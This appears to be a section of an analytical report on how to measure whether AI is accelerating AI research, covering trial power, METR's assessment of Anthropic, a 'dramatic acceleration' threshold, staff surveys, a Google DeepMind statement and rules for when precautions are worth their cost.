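In a trial as precise as METR's first, power falls from 80% to 30% if withheld tasks make a true speedup of 1.25x look like 1.12x on average. Both main estimates from METR's second trial were nulls in this sense, and Becker and colleagues thought refusals had biased them downwards. Someone who treated these estimates as results from a trial with 80% power would have become far too confident that AI was not helping.

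The same bias makes a significant speedup more convincing, because a trial that understates the benefit of AI rarely produces a false alarm. Organizers who expect developers to withhold the tasks where AI helps most can still run a useful trial if they agree beforehand to treat a null result as only weak evidence against a speedup.

The bottom row of the table is closest to the situation in late 2026, when most people who follow the subject already think AI is speeding up research. A null result from a good trial would still leave the probability of a speedup at 65%, and many readers would reasonably doubt the trial before changing their minds. The estimated size of the speedup would be more informative. For example, a confidence interval of 0.9x to 1.2x would be strong evidence against claims that AI makes researchers several times as fast on that kind of task.

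### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to judge this question inside a company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The project took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica also lists employee surveys among the evidence.

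The main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

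METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details about bottlenecks.

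No published description of this evidence includes a randomized trial. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic provided training metrics, benchmark scores, forecasts, interviews and "AI speedup analyses". Those analyses could include an experiment, but the phrase could equally describe a staff survey. METR published its own pilot with two models 25 days later.

Without a trial, it is hard to tell whether AI's help caused the acceleration or merely coincided with it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, but the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this may have come from reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they were still poor.

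dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's published data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

A trial inside the company could help settle this, because the competing explanations imply very different effects on staff productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, since growth in training compute also contributes. She puts the necessary algorithmic speedup at two to three times. Researchers' labor is only one input to better algorithms, and if computing power for experiments matters equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that amount, or about four to nine times.

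A 4x speedup is easy to detect. If tasks vary as much as they did in METR's first trial, a 25-task trial that found a speedup of that size would have an interval from about 2.5x to 6.5x. If the trial found only 1.5x, AI's help could hardly explain a doubling of progress, and nostalgebraist's account would look much more likely. The tasks would have to cover all of research, including decisions about which experiments to run, and arranging that is much harder than getting a sample of 25.

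The assessment is also relevant to the bottleneck formula. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labor has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against the strictest views about bottlenecks, though he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. His argument depends on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it is weaker if reasoning training caused it instead.

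### A threshold of two and an estimate of 1.97

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's policy counts progress as "dramatic acceleration" when two conditions are both met. Capabilities must progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation of research must be a plausible cause.

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than it had been. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed even less certainty in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading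 indicator in that version.

METR concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's private wording is compatible with that conclusion, but anyone who had read only the public report would probably have thought the threshold was further away. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it had already met it.

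No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A trial comparing two models would need about 53,000 tasks to detect a difference that small. METR's interval for the benchmark trend, from 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly even odds that the true figure was above 2. If a policy depends on which side of 2 the best estimate falls, the company can reach either conclusion through small choices in the analysis. A better policy would set an acceptable level of doubt in advance, for example by requiring action once there is a 25% chance that the factor is above 2. Anthropic would probably have met that condition by August.

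### Staff surveys

Companies rely on surveys partly because they take little time. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report that May and criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small sample.

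METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which is what an early warning is meant to catch.

Even a large, careful survey has to define "productivity gain". *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses a reported 4x gain among Anthropic's staff. This could mean that AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, which the post calls very unlikely. An employee who answers "4x" may only mean that she writes code four times as fast. If coding is half her job, the bottleneck formula gives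 an overall speedup of 1.6x.

Cotra reports that Anthropic staff now informally estimate their uplift at about 12x, which she notes is close to her own rough estimate of 10x for the labor speedup behind METR's findings. But her estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and people have badly misjudged their own speed before.

### A statement from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has also credited AI with speeding up the company's work. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

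A remark like this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. A "major factor" could mean a 10% gain or a doubling, and the head of a laboratory has reasons to stress how advanced its methods are. Faster releases do not show how large the effect is either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

A benchmark trend, on the other hand, can hide a large effect. Cotra points out that each further improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress that would otherwise have slowed could stay at its old rate because AI is doing a growing share of the research. A steady benchmark trend is therefore weak evidence that uplift is small, and a trial could find a large effect in a company whose trend shows no acceleration.

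An outside evaluator could measure the trend at Google DeepMind as METR did at Anthropic. The evaluator would have to use the same method for both companies, because METR's estimate for Anthropic varied so much with the choice of analysis.

### Which decisions can wait for a trial

A trial usually takes about half a year to produce a result, so the first question is whether a decision can wait that long.

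| Decision | Can it wait for a trial? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a new model more freedom in a company's own research | No | Tests of the model, records of incidents, staff reports |
| Tightening security or alerting a government | No | Benchmark trends, internal data, outside assessments |
| Setting thresholds for next year's policy | Usually | A trial together with surveys and benchmark trends |
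| Deciding how far to discount staff estimates | Yes | A trial that includes the survey's questions |

For the urgent decisions, a simple rule is to compare the cost of acting unnecessarily with the loss from acting too late. If *p* is the probability of acceleration, acting now makes sense when

$$p \times \text{loss from acting too late} > \text{cost of acting}$$

After a null result from the trial with 80% power, *p* was 8%, so precautions are worthwhile only if a late response would do more than about 12 times as much harm as the precautions themselves. After a null result from the biased trial, *p* was 24% and the ratio is about four. Precautions that do little harm, such as restricting access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), could easily meet either threshold, but halting a training run might meet neither.

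Before the trial starts, the organizers should choose the acceleration that matters, convert it into a speedup on tasks using estimates of *c* and of the need for computing power, and check that the trial is large enough to detect that speedup. If no speedup on tasks would be enough, as when the target is a 3.5x overall acceleration and AI affects only half of the work, then either the trial covers too few kinds of task or the assumption of a strict bottleneck is wrong.

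While the trial runs, the company should keep collecting the faster evidence. A survey can go out with every new model, as long as the questions stay the same. Trial participants should answer those questions too, about the tasks they have just done, so that the organizers can calculate

$$\text{corrected uplift} = \text{survey estimate} \times \frac{\text{speedup measured in the trial}}{\text{speedup that participants reported}}$$

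Suppose participants report a 3x speedup and the trial measures 2x. Estimates from the company's other staff would then be cut by a third, so a reported 3x becomes 2x, and a reported 4.5x six months later becomes 3x. In METR's first trial, participants reported 1.25x and the trial measured 0.84x, which also implies a cut of about a third. The same correction would reduce the 12x reported by Anthropic's staff to about 8x, but it comes from small tasks done with early 2025 tools and may be far off for people who now manage teams of agents.

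The correction has to be rechecked because people's enthusiasm can change. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, an increase of about 1.5-fold. The measured speedup of the developers who returned for METR's second trial rose by a similar factor, 1.45, over a somewhat shorter period. The match is only mildly encouraging because the trial figure is very uncertain and the survey question was about value rather than speed.

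Two calibration trials of 100 tasks each could reliably detect a change in the correction only if it were about 1.6-fold or larger. They would therefore show whether staff had begun to exaggerate greatly. If the correction shifts by that much, the company should treat the survey trend since the previous trial as unreliable and rely more on benchmarks and outside assessments until it has repeated the trial.
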